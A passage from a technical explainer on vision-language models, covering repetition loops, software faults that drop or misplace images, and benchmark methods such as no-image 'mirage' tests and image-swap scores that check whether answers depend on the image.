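The last is to crop the image to the line in question. Cropping removes the surrounding text and also lets the line keep more of its pixels. To separate these two effects, one can paste the line onto a blank page at its original size. The white space is unlikely to reduce accuracy. When Schild and de Melo covered the irrelevant parts of high-resolution images with white, every model they tested answered more accurately.

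| Change to the image | Result | Likely cause of the original error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher resolution | The word is now correct | Shrinking had made the print illegible |
| Higher resolution | The same wrong word remains | The language prior, or a scan that was already illegible |
| Higher resolution | The answer varies from size to size | Barely legible print, or sensitivity to patch borders and image proportions |
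| Random letters in place of the word | The model copies them correctly | The print was legible and the prior replaced the word |
| Random letters in place of the word | The model miscopies them | Print that is too small, or difficulty in spelling out unfamiliar strings; try again with larger letters |
| Crop to the line | The word is now correct | Too much text for the token limit, or interference from the rest of the page |
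| Crop to the line | The same wrong word remains, though a person can read the crop | Most likely the language prior |

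## When does a repeated answer come from decoding or software?

A repetition loop happens within one output and usually develops while the model generates text. An image-invariant answer is the same output for different images. It can come from the language prior, or from software that drops the image or returns an earlier answer. Some faults cause both problems by making the model write the same meaningless word over and over, whatever the image shows.

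### How a loop keeps going

When a model keeps transcribing the mint tea line of the café receipt, the visual tokens stay the same, and its input changes only by gaining another copy of the line each cycle. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes this repetition as self-reinforcing, since each copy makes the next one more probable.

If a repeated line takes ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.999, the chance of writing the whole line again is 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. The model therefore has about a 1% chance of leaving the loop each cycle. About 37% of such loops (0.99¹⁰⁰) are still running after 100 cycles. If the chance of leaving stayed at 1%, only about one loop in 3,800 would last the 819 cycles needed to fill an output limit of 8,192 tokens.

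Self-reinforcement makes the chance of leaving shrink as the copies pile up. Say it starts at 20% and halves with every cycle. The share of loops that never end is then

(1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × … ≈ 0.65

With a constant 20% chance, only about 1% of loops would survive 20 cycles.

These figures are for sampling. Under greedy decoding, the model leaves a loop only when another token becomes more probable than the repeated one, so a token with a probability of just 0.6 at every step would repeat until the output reaches its length limit.

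### How often models loop

Published rates depend heavily on the task and on what counts as a loop. Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition*, had models transcribe 2,465 handwritten lines. The models then corrected the output of Tesseract, the traditional OCR program, with the image in view. Cardoso and colleagues used 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese. Zhang counted the outputs that had to be discarded from the POPE questions in the blurring study. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *VIDEOSTF*, tested ten models on descriptions of everyday videos. Two open Qwen models appear in most of these studies:

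| Task | What counts as a loop | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribing Urdu | A phrase of one to four words, three or more times in a row | 1.66% | 0.81% |
| Correcting Tesseract's Urdu | A phrase of two to four words, three or more times | 3.37% | 1.42% |
| Transcribing Portuguese pages | Output reaches the token limit and contains repeated passages | 2.42% | 5.65% |
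| Yes-or-no questions about photographs | A meaningless token repeated instead of an answer | 67% (333 of 500) | 28% (141 of 500) |
| Describing videos | Any sequence of five tokens that occurs more than once | not tested | 8% to 13% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5 produced no loops in either part of the Urdu study. This is only weak evidence that commercial models are less prone to looping, because the Qwen models ran in a compressed 4-bit form and on different serving software.

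Results also differ between studies on which Qwen model loops more. Qwen3-VL-8B looped less than half as often as Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Urdu, but more than twice as often on Portuguese pages (28 pages against 12). Two models built for text extraction looped more than either on the Portuguese pages, GLM-OCR 12% of the time and DeepSeek-OCR 22%. A model that rarely loops can still transcribe poorly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped on only 0.6% of the pages, but its transcription score was 0.549, compared with 0.839 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

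The video figures use the loosest definition of repetition. A description that mentions "the man in the blue shirt" twice would count, which partly explains why rates ran as high as 91%. Comparing models is more informative. Two versions of LLaVA-Video share the same language model, but with eight frames per video, the version trained only on video repeated itself in 63% of descriptions and the other in 3%. Cao and colleagues found that phrases such as "continues to" are common in the captions used to train some of these models. This suggests that training data can make a model prone to repetition before decoding settings have any effect.

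Zhang's rates are much higher than those for transcription, even though answers were limited to eight tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-32B produced this kind of output on only four of the 500 questions, and the two LLaVA models and Idefics3 never did. Zhang excluded the affected answers instead of counting them as errors, so the reported POPE accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is based on 167 answers. The same model looped on 67% of simple questions in one set-up and 2% of full pages in another, so its weights alone are unlikely to be the cause.

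### Penalties against loops

Decoding software can discourage loops by lowering the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A common method, the repetition penalty, divides positive scores by a number θ and multiplies negative scores by it. A score of 20 becomes 19.0 at θ = 1.05 and 15.4 at θ = 1.3. These changes divide the token's odds against an unpenalised token by about 2.6 and 100, respectively. A frequency penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount for each earlier occurrence, so the total penalty grows as the loop continues. At a setting of 0.1, the score of a token that has appeared 50 times falls by 5.

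Both kinds also penalise repetition that is really on the page. A receipt, for example, has a pound sign on every line and the same digits throughout. If it lists mint tea twice, a rule against repeating any three-token sequence would prevent a correct transcription.

In the Urdu study, the Qwen models still looped with a mild repetition penalty of 1.05. Yaqoob and colleagues had tried a penalty of 1.3 with a ban on repeated three-token sequences, but dropped this combination because it made models add invented commentary. Users of the text-extraction model PaddleOCR-VL describe a similar trade-off in *paddleOCR-VL repeat tokens forever*. A frequency penalty of 0.1 stopped the endless output, but one user found the remaining text worse. A newer version of the serving software also stopped the endless output for that user, though the model still repeated tokens. Cao and colleagues found that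 repetition penalties were the only common remedy that reduced repetition in video descriptions, but stronger penalties made the descriptions less faithful to the video. Top-k sampling, which limits the choice to the k most probable tokens, did not help.

Developers can also train models to avoid loops. In *HunyuanOCR-1.5*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) describe the reinforcement learning of Tencent's text-extraction model. An output gets a reward of zero if it exceeds the task's length limit or ends in a short unit of text that repeats more than a set number of times in a row.

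The training method is a variant of GRPO, so these zero rewards discourage loops only when other attempts at the same page score higher. If every attempt loops, the model learns nothing from the page. The repetition check also covers only the end of the output, so it misses cases where the model repeats a paragraph several times and then continues with other text. If the threshold is too low, the check would penalize a correct transcription of a receipt that ends in four identical lines.

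Cardoso and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. They deliberately kept looping transcriptions among the rejected examples. All five models trained this way looped less often than the same models after ordinary fine-tuning. The clearest case is Gemma 3 4B, whose loop rate fell from 16.1% to 4.0%. Nanonets-OCR2-3B had the largest relative reduction, 87.6%, but this was a drop from eight pages to one. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct transcriptions lowered the loop rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 2.4% to 1.6% but raised that of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 0.6% to 3.2%.

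### When the image gets lost on the way

Other faults come from the code that builds the prompt, runs the network and returns the text, not from the model's weights. Most of the evidence for them comes from bug reports, where a user may describe the symptom accurately but only guess at the cause.

A prompt can lack the placeholder that marks where the visual tokens belong. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, checks for this and stops with an error. In *Qwen 2.5 Image inference error*, a user posted the error message from a case where vLLM received one image but found no place for it in the prompt. A forgotten placeholder is the likely cause, according to the message. Software without such a check could discard the image, and the model would then answer from the question alone.

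A failed upload has the same effect, but the input token count reveals it. With Qwen3.8, the café receipt and the question should take about 1,270 tokens, so a total of about 20 means the image never arrived.

The chat template can also be wrong. It combines the instructions, the user's messages and the image placeholders into one sequence, in the format the model learned during training. In *fix*, a proposed change to the program vllm-mlx, janhilgard describes template code that kept only the text of the last user message, so an instruction such as "Return only JSON" never reached the model. The program also lacked the correct end marker for Qwen3 models, so they kept writing until they hit the output limit.

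The most serious fault on janhilgard's list involved the key-value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The program processed the prompt and image but discarded these results, so the model wrote its answer from an empty cache. When given a plain red image, the model produced unrelated text before the repair and answered "red" after it. Because janhilgard is a collaborator on the project and tested the repair, this is stronger evidence than a user's guess, though no second developer had confirmed the diagnosis.

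Developers did confirm a subtler fault in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. In *Eval bug*, mattjcly (2025) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a short story followed by a picture of Pikachu, a cartoon character, and asked what the picture showed. The model replied that there was no image, although the log recorded 289 image tokens. Gemma 3 4B recognised Pikachu in the same program. mattjcly noticed that the image's first position number was zero, even though the image came after a long text. The developer ngxson then found and fixed a mistake in how the code set up the list of positions. ngxson had earlier suspected that the program miscounted how many positions an image takes up, but a change based on that idea made no difference when mattjcly tested it. A correct token count therefore doesn't show that the model can use the image.

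### Batches, result caches and number formats

To process several requests together, software pads the shorter ones with filler tokens until all have the same length. If the filler goes on the right, it sits between the prompt and the answer, and the model has to continue from the filler. In *Batch inference gives addCriterion*, clyao-123 ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a batch of two requests, one with two images and one that only asked "Who are you?" The model answered the text question with the meaningless word "addCriterion". With padding on the left, it answered normally. Another user fixed the problem by returning to an older version of Transformers, the Hugging Face library that runs the model.

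Users reported these findings, and Qwen's developers have not confirmed them in the thread. The library does check for the problem in one case, when a user combines batches with a faster attention method. It then stops the program with a message to use left padding, which dingguofeng quotes in *Batch Inference会报错* ("batch inference gives an error").

Zhang gives "addCriterion" as an example of the token that models repeated in the POPE test, which was also run with Transformers. Zhang blames greedy decoding, but that alone does not explain why the 32-billion-parameter model almost never had the problem. A software fault could have caused some of these outputs, though the shared word does not prove it. If there was a fault, it may have affected more than the discarded answers, because Zhang kept the same samples when calculating the Visual Sensitivity Index.

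A faulty cache could make a program return one image's description for another. Many programs store earlier work under a key and reuse it when that key comes up again. If the key depends only on the text and the image placeholders, two receipts of the same size with the same question get the same key. Photographs that look alike could also share a key if it is based on a rough summary of the image.

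In *Identical responses returned for similar-but-different input images*, BelieveDiffusion reports that Qwen3-VL-30B, running on vllm-mlx, described several similar images in a row in exactly the same words. The description was partly wrong for all but the first image. BelieveDiffusion suspected a cache, but no developer had replied. The model itself might also give the same description for similar images. Sending the images in reverse order can help distinguish the two causes. A cache would then return the description of the image that was originally last, while a model that cannot tell the images apart should give the same text as before.

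Number formats can also cause failures. The 16-bit format fp16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504. Anything larger becomes infinity, and a calculation such as infinity minus infinity gives NaN, short for "not a number". NaN values then spread through the network to the scores for the next token. Another 16-bit format, bf16, covers almost the same range as 32-bit numbers but stores fewer digits. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang reports that InternVL3-8B produced NaN scores in fp16 and that switching to bf16 solved the problem, which is consistent with overflow as the cause.

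Some software may still pick a token when the scores are invalid, and it could then pick the same one at every step for every image. If the software defaults to the first entry in the vocabulary, Qwen2.5-VL would output a row of exclamation marks.

Lower precision does not always cause loops. Cardoso and colleagues compressed their two best models, except for the vision encoder and output layer, and the loop rates stayed at 0.40% and 0.20%. But in *Repetitive Output Content for Inference* (2025), the chip maker MediaTek traced repeated replies from a text-only Qwen model to its software and settings. The tested solution combines a software upgrade, a different value for masking out tokens and a change to the compression method, so the test does not show which of these mattered.

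### Checking the software in order

Before concluding that the model causes repeated answers, a researcher can run five checks. Greedy decoding is best for the first four because it keeps random variation from obscuring the results.

1. **Inspect the prompt and the visual-token count.** Print the prompt after the software has applied the chat template, and check that it contains the instructions, the question and one place for each image. Then compare the number of visual tokens with the number expected for the image's size. With an API that hides the prompt, send the same question with and without the image and compare the input-token counts that it reports.

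2. **Send two solid-colour images.** Make a red and a blue image of the same size, and ask what colour each one is without naming any colours in the question. A model that receives no image might guess one colour correctly, but it would give the same answer to both. Keep the rest of the prompt as it is in the real experiment, because the llama.cpp fault appeared when a story came before the image. This test shows only that coarse information gets through. janhilgard also used a picture of the words "Hello World", which tests whether the model can read large print.

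3. **Disable caching.** Turn off any reuse of earlier results, restart the program and send the images again. If the program has no such setting, reverse their order.

4. **Compare with the maker's reference code.** Qwen, for example, publishes a short script for a single image with the model. Run it on the same image in the number format the maker recommends, and compare the input tokens before comparing the answers. If the reference code works, add batching, compression and the experiment's own serving software one at a time until the fault returns. The user who filed *Bug Report* for Gemma 4 12B automated part of this comparison with a script that checks whether the most probable next token changes when a request runs in a padded batch instead of alone. If the reference code fails as well, the model is the more likely cause, though the two set-ups may share a faulty library.

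5. **Change the decoding settings.** Start with the output limit. In the Urdu study, a limit of 128 tokens cut off 294 of Claude Sonnet 5's responses because the model had used up the allowance on its reasoning. All of them succeeded with a limit of 1,024. For loops, try a mild repetition penalty and check that it does not remove genuine repetition from the transcription.

Changing the decoding settings before finding the cause of a repeated answer can hide the fault. A repetition penalty may turn an obvious loop into fluent text that is just as wrong. Sampling can make a model seem to respond to images it never received. For example, if a model receives no images and answers "yes" with probability 0.9 to every question about card payment, its sampled answers for two receipts will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

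## How can one test whether an answer depends on the image?

Even when the software passes the image to the model correctly, the answer may not depend on the image. Ordinary accuracy scores can't show whether it does, because a model can also get the correct answer from the wording of the question.

### Early hallucination scores

CHAIR, a measure from 2018, scores a caption by dividing the number of mentioned objects that are not in the photograph by the total number of objects mentioned. A caption that mentions a table, a cup and a fork scores 33% if only the fork is missing from the photograph. CHAIR checks only object types on a fixed list, and it favours generic captions. "A table" scores 0%, the best possible result, however much else the photograph shows.

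POPE (2023) divides its yes-or-no questions evenly between objects that are in the photograph and objects that are not, so a model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" has an accuracy of 50%. Always answering "yes" inflates the F1 score, which POPE also reports. Precision is then 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 67%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

HallusionBench, also from 2023, tests models with the same question on an original image and an edited one. One of its scores gives credit only if the model answers correctly for both images. If the edit reverses the correct answer, a model that always says "yes" gets no pairs right, while random guessing gets 25% right on average.

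### Questions with no image at all

A simpler test is to leave the image out. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) coined the term "mirage" in *Mirage* and built a test for mirages called Phantom-0. It has 200 questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, bird species, licence plates and handwriting. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The questions come without images, and the prompt doesn't mention that one is missing. GPT-5 then checked the replies, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

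The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. The scoring rule may overstate this rate somewhat, because it also counts empty replies and general remarks that describe no image as mirages.

Many of the invented details were very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to transcribe a handwritten note, it invented a reminder about milk's expiry date, while Gemini 2.5 Pro invented a written apology. GPT-5 identified a missing tissue sample as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the same sample as heart muscle.

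Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease far more often, frequently heart attack, melanoma or carcinoma. In this test they told the model that one image was attached, which by itself makes mirages more likely.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When told to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues found that a similar instruction had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, lowering the rate. They used different models and supplied blank or wrong images instead of none, so it isn't clear which difference matters. It is safest to measure the mirage rate with the exact prompt an experiment will use.

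Models noticed missing images more often in the developers' chat apps than through the API, though adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of the difference. A quick trial in a chat app can therefore make a model look safer than it will be in an automated experiment.

### Catching a bad image before the answer

Software can also check the image before it releases an answer. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, built a filter from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At each layer of CLIP's image encoder, the filter compares the question with every patch and averages the ten best matches. If the image belongs to the question, the match usually grows stronger in the later layers. The filter combines four numbers into one score:

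score = 0.50 × final match + 0.25 × late-layer match + 0.15 × gain from early to late layers + 0.10 × slope

The test covered 19,004 inputs from ten domains. Each question was paired in turn with its own image, another image from the same domain, an image from a different domain, and a black image. The mirage rate is the share of all inputs that are invalid and still get through. It cannot exceed 75%, because a quarter of the inputs are valid. Multiplying it by 4/3 gives the share of invalid inputs that get through, which is easier to compare with other studies.

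| Method | Mirage rate, share of all inputs | Share of invalid inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, 14 models | 57.3% to 75.0% | 76% to 100% |
| CLIP filter alone | 7.5% | 10% |
| Filter combined with other signals | 5.9% to 7.2% | 8% to 10% |

The combined version adds a check for blank images, a guess at the domain and the model's own judgement of whether the image fits.

The filter also blocks some valid images. It sorted inputs into valid, unrelated and blank with 83.5% accuracy, so it got 16.5% wrong. Invalid inputs that got through account for 7.5 points of that, leaving 9. If those were all valid images, the filter blocked 9 / 25 = 36% of the valid ones. The true share is probably lower, because confusing a blank image with an unrelated one also counts as an error.

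A filter like this can establish that the image suits the question. The model may still answer without using the image, so experiments also need to test the answers.

### How much accuracy survives without images

Asadi and colleagues ran a blind test on six benchmarks, asking their questions with and without the images. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

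GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when averaged over the benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

The score makes no allowance for lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right with images and 56% without. Its mirage score is 56 / 80 = 70%. Guessing alone would give 25%, and subtracting that from both figures gives

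(56 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 31 / 55 ≈ 56%

The correction matters most for yes-or-no questions. A model that reads images well but has to guess at random without them might score 80% with images and 50% without. Its mirage score would be 62.5%, even though it got no useful information from the text, and its corrected score would be zero.

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, gave five open models 5,000 multiple-choice questions from the medical benchmark GMAI-MMBench. Accuracy was 47.4% with the real images and 26.0% with black ones, and chance was 23.8%. The models therefore kept 55% of their accuracy without the real images, but only 9% after chance is subtracted from both scores.

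One can apply the same correction to three of the benchmarks in the Stanford study, because the study lists how many questions three models answered correctly without images. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM have five options per question, and MMMU-Pro has four.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
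| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

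Even after the correction, the models kept between a quarter and nearly two thirds of their above-chance accuracy, so the main finding holds in a weaker form. Asadi and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. These counts do not fit that claim. Images raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 36.7 points from 32.1% on MicroVQA, and by 39.9 points from 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM. Perhaps the counts come from a different run.

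Accuracy without images also depends on how often a model answers. A response that only points out the missing image gets no credit, so a model's accuracy can fall below chance. A low mirage score can therefore mean either that the questions require their images or that the model often declined to answer.

### What the questions give away

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer a benchmark's questions from the text alone. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, the model beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations of what the X-rays showed.

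The radiologists were at a disadvantage because they hadn't practised on 100,000 questions from the same source. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA's questions and answer options contain patterns that give away many of the answers. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, which may not have learned those patterns. Familiarity with a benchmark does seem to help them, though, since naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The prompts in the main blind test also named the benchmark, which may have raised the mirage scores.

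Benchmark developers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they just left the image out. Accuracy was higher without the instruction in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, higher with it in five and equal in two. They suggest that a model which behaves as if it had an image draws on cues that it doesn't use when openly guessing. The experiment can't establish this, since it used one model and one wording, and the instruction also asked for reasons. Whatever the explanation, asking a model to guess can miss questions that it would answer correctly if the image were just left out.

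Asadi and colleagues also propose B-Clean, a filter for existing benchmarks. It runs every candidate model without images and removes each question that at least one model gets right. The models then answer the remaining questions with images.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
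| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on every benchmark. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on the last two, though one of the two gaps was small.

Much of what B-Clean removes is due to lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%. B-Clean would discard about half of a benchmark whose text gave no clues to the answers, and with ten models it would discard about 89%.

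Filtering can also lower a model's accuracy for a reason unrelated to text cues. Suppose a model reads half of the images correctly and guesses among five options on the rest, scoring 50% + 10% = 60%. If it makes the same guess with and without the image, the filter removes every question on which that guess is right. The model then scores 50%, although the text never helped it. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, probably because the filter had kept the questions on which its guess without the image was wrong. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend filtered scores only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

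### Swapping one image for another

Removing the image puts a model in an unusual situation, and its reaction may have little to do with how it processes real images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, for example, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding, such as pneumonia, but supplied random noise or a photograph of a cat instead. Every answer from three models that did use the image when given real X-rays was "no", so their accuracy equalled the share of those questions whose correct answer was "no".

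An image-swap test supplies a real image of the right kind. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated each question with two X-rays from other patients. For one of them the correct answer was the same as for the original, and for the other it was the opposite. Their score is

S = P(answer changes | correct answer changes) − P(answer changes | correct answer stays the same)

The score includes only questions that the model answered correctly with the original X-ray. A perfect reader changes every answer in the first case and none in the second, and so scores 100%.

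A model that always gives the same answer scores 0 − 0 = 0 because it never switches. A model that answers at random also scores zero. For example, a model might answer "yes" to "Did the customer pay by card?" 90% of the time, whatever the receipt shows. After a correct "yes", it switches to "no" with probability 0.1 for either replacement, so the difference is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. After a correct "no", it switches to "yes" with probability 0.9 for either replacement, and the difference is again zero.

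The same result follows from a second way of writing the score. An unchanged answer is right when the correct answer stays the same, and a changed answer is right when it flips. Every question has one replacement with the finding and one without, so

S = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Among the replacements, sensitivity is the share of "yes" cases that the model gets right, and specificity is the share of "no" cases that it gets right. A model that answers "yes" at random with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, so S is zero for any p.

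The study covered eight systems. Two received only the question, and one, RAD-DINO, was a simple classifier that used only the image. All figures are percentages. Accuracy is based on 2,548 questions, except for RAD-DINO, which answered 1,852.

| System | Accuracy | Answers changed, correct answer the same | Answers changed, correct answer reversed | Swap score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2 | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
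| Gemma 4 26B | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma 27B (text only) | 55.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 40.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medical images, said "yes" to every question it answered. Mistral Small 4 changed some answers, but it did so almost as often when it should have kept them as when it should have changed them, and its score is indistinguishable from zero. Counting only changed answers would have made it appear to use the X-rays. The three other vision-language models clearly used them, but each kept about half of its correct answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong.

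Accuracy was misleading for several systems. The text-only MedGemma scored higher than two models that received the X-rays. On a block of 452 questions where every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, ahead of Gemma 4. Always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On 80 cases where the finding was also always present, LLaVA-Med-7B got every case right, while the best of three radiologists scored 81.3%. On 200 cases split evenly between present and absent findings, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

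A positive swap score doesn't prove that a model responded to the finding itself. The replacement X-rays were matched only on whether the finding was present, so a model could also respond to a medical device or to how the X-ray was taken. When Lotfinia and colleagues kept only cases where all three X-rays had the same view, the four systems that used images still scored between 16.1 and 33.5. The scores also combine findings with very different results. Those four systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation when the label was reversed, but three of them changed only 2% to 6% of those about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

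The systems fell into the same groups on a second collection of X-rays, which makes the result more convincing. Swap tests with fewer questions give less precise scores. For example, with 100 questions and change rates of 50% and 25%, the score is 25 points with a margin of error of about 13 points.

### When the prompt already contains the answer

Other text in the prompt can make a model less sensitive to the image. In *Modalens* (2026), Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues gave chest X-rays and the radiologists' reports to MedGemma 27B. They then swapped the X-ray for one from another examination, usually of the same patient, but kept the report. Over 44,786 trials, the answer changed 4.26% of the time with the report and 20.94% without it.

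These rates cover all swaps, whether or not the correct answer changed. According to the labels, it changed in 9,347 trials (20.9%), so a perfect reader without the report would have changed about 21% of its answers. The model without the report changed 20.94%, but this rate doesn't show whether it changed the right ones. For atelectasis and support devices, it answered "yes" almost regardless of the X-ray.

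With the report, the changes didn't follow the labels. Under a slightly different prompt, the model changed 4.30% of its answers when the label changed and 4.81% when it didn't. The difference of −0.5 points is close to zero, as it would be for a model that ignored the X-ray. The report often answered the question, so the model had some reason to rely on it. But warning the model that the report might be wrong, or might not describe the X-ray, made no clear difference. In a smaller test with one question per case, the answer changed 1.50% of the time with the warning and 1.22% without it.

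The labels came from reports and contain errors, which limits how well the study can measure correct reading. These errors don't affect the large drop in sensitivity when the report was present. If an experiment's prompt describes the image, even in passing, a swap test should include that description.

### Same image, different question

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), Singla, Garg and colleagues kept the images fixed and varied the questions. They took 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. Gemini based three of them on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, and the fourth on the image alone. Wording further from the original should give a model fewer clues in the text to guess from.

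All eleven models did worst on the fourth version. A selection:

| Model | Original question | New question using the original and sub-questions | New question from the image alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 58.7% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.8% | 54.8% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 58.5% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1% | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 54.3% | 31.6% |
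| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 36.1% | 15.9% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 29.1% | 10.0% |

Singla and colleagues conclude that open models fall furthest on these questions, to between 10% and 16%. Their results show that this is not a general rule, because the best model on the fourth version is Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model.

The drop is also poor evidence that models had been relying on the text. Without the images, six open models got only 5% to 9% of the original questions right. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, lost 27 points between the original questions and the fourth version, far more than it could have gained from the text alone. Scores probably fell because the new questions were harder. Claude rated their difficulty at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for the originals. They were also harder to write correctly, since human reviewers corrected 42.8% of Gemini's reference answers for the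 fourth version and 12% to 22% for the others.

So the benchmark varies more than phrasing. A cleaner design would reword each question without changing what it asks or its correct answer. The results without images are more informative, and they contrast sharply with the Stanford study, where models kept most of their accuracy. The difference may come from the questions or the models, or both, because no frontier model was tested without images.

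### When an unchanged answer is right

A model can be right to give the same answer to two different images. Two café receipts may both show a card payment, or the question may not need an image, as when someone shows a model a kidney scan and asks what kidneys do. A test that counts every unchanged answer as a failure would penalise these correct answers.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested whether confidence scores could identify answers that don't depend on the image. They replaced each medical image with three everyday photographs, one at a time, and called an answer image-invariant if its full text stayed the same all three times. They reasoned that a useful confidence score should be lower for such answers.

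On SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays and other scans, only 258 of 10,470 answers were image-invariant, and these were 13.3 points more accurate than the rest. A well-calibrated confidence score should therefore have been higher for them, not lower, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues dropped the test for SLAKE. The image-invariant answers may have been more accurate because SLAKE includes questions about medical knowledge that a model can largely answer without the scan.

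High confidence is not a sign that a model used the image. On GMAI-MMBench, image-invariant answers were slightly less accurate than the others, by 1.7 points on average over four models, so lower confidence in them was justified. Only one of nine confidence scores, obtained by asking the model whether its own answer is correct, was significantly lower for these answers. That difference was no longer significant when the analysis included a fifth model, which had only five image-invariant answers. In the chest X-ray study, Lotfinia and colleagues covered the relevant region of the image. The systems were on average less confident in correct answers that changed as a result than in those that stayed the same.

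The number of answers that stay the same when the image changes also depends on how strictly one compares them. Under exact matching, LLaVA-NeXT-13B had 1,106 such answers out of 5,000 and Gemma 3 27B had five. Gemma may use images more, but exact matching also favours models that write long answers, since one different word makes an answer count as changed. Comparing only the final choice or the extracted value avoids this problem.

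Swap tests use images with different correct answers, so an unchanged answer must be wrong for one of them. If the question is whether a customer paid by card, the test can pair a receipt paid by card with one paid in cash. A third receipt, also paid by card, shows how often the model changes its answer when the correct answer stays the same.

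## How is text extraction scored, and what do the scores miss?

### Character and word error rates

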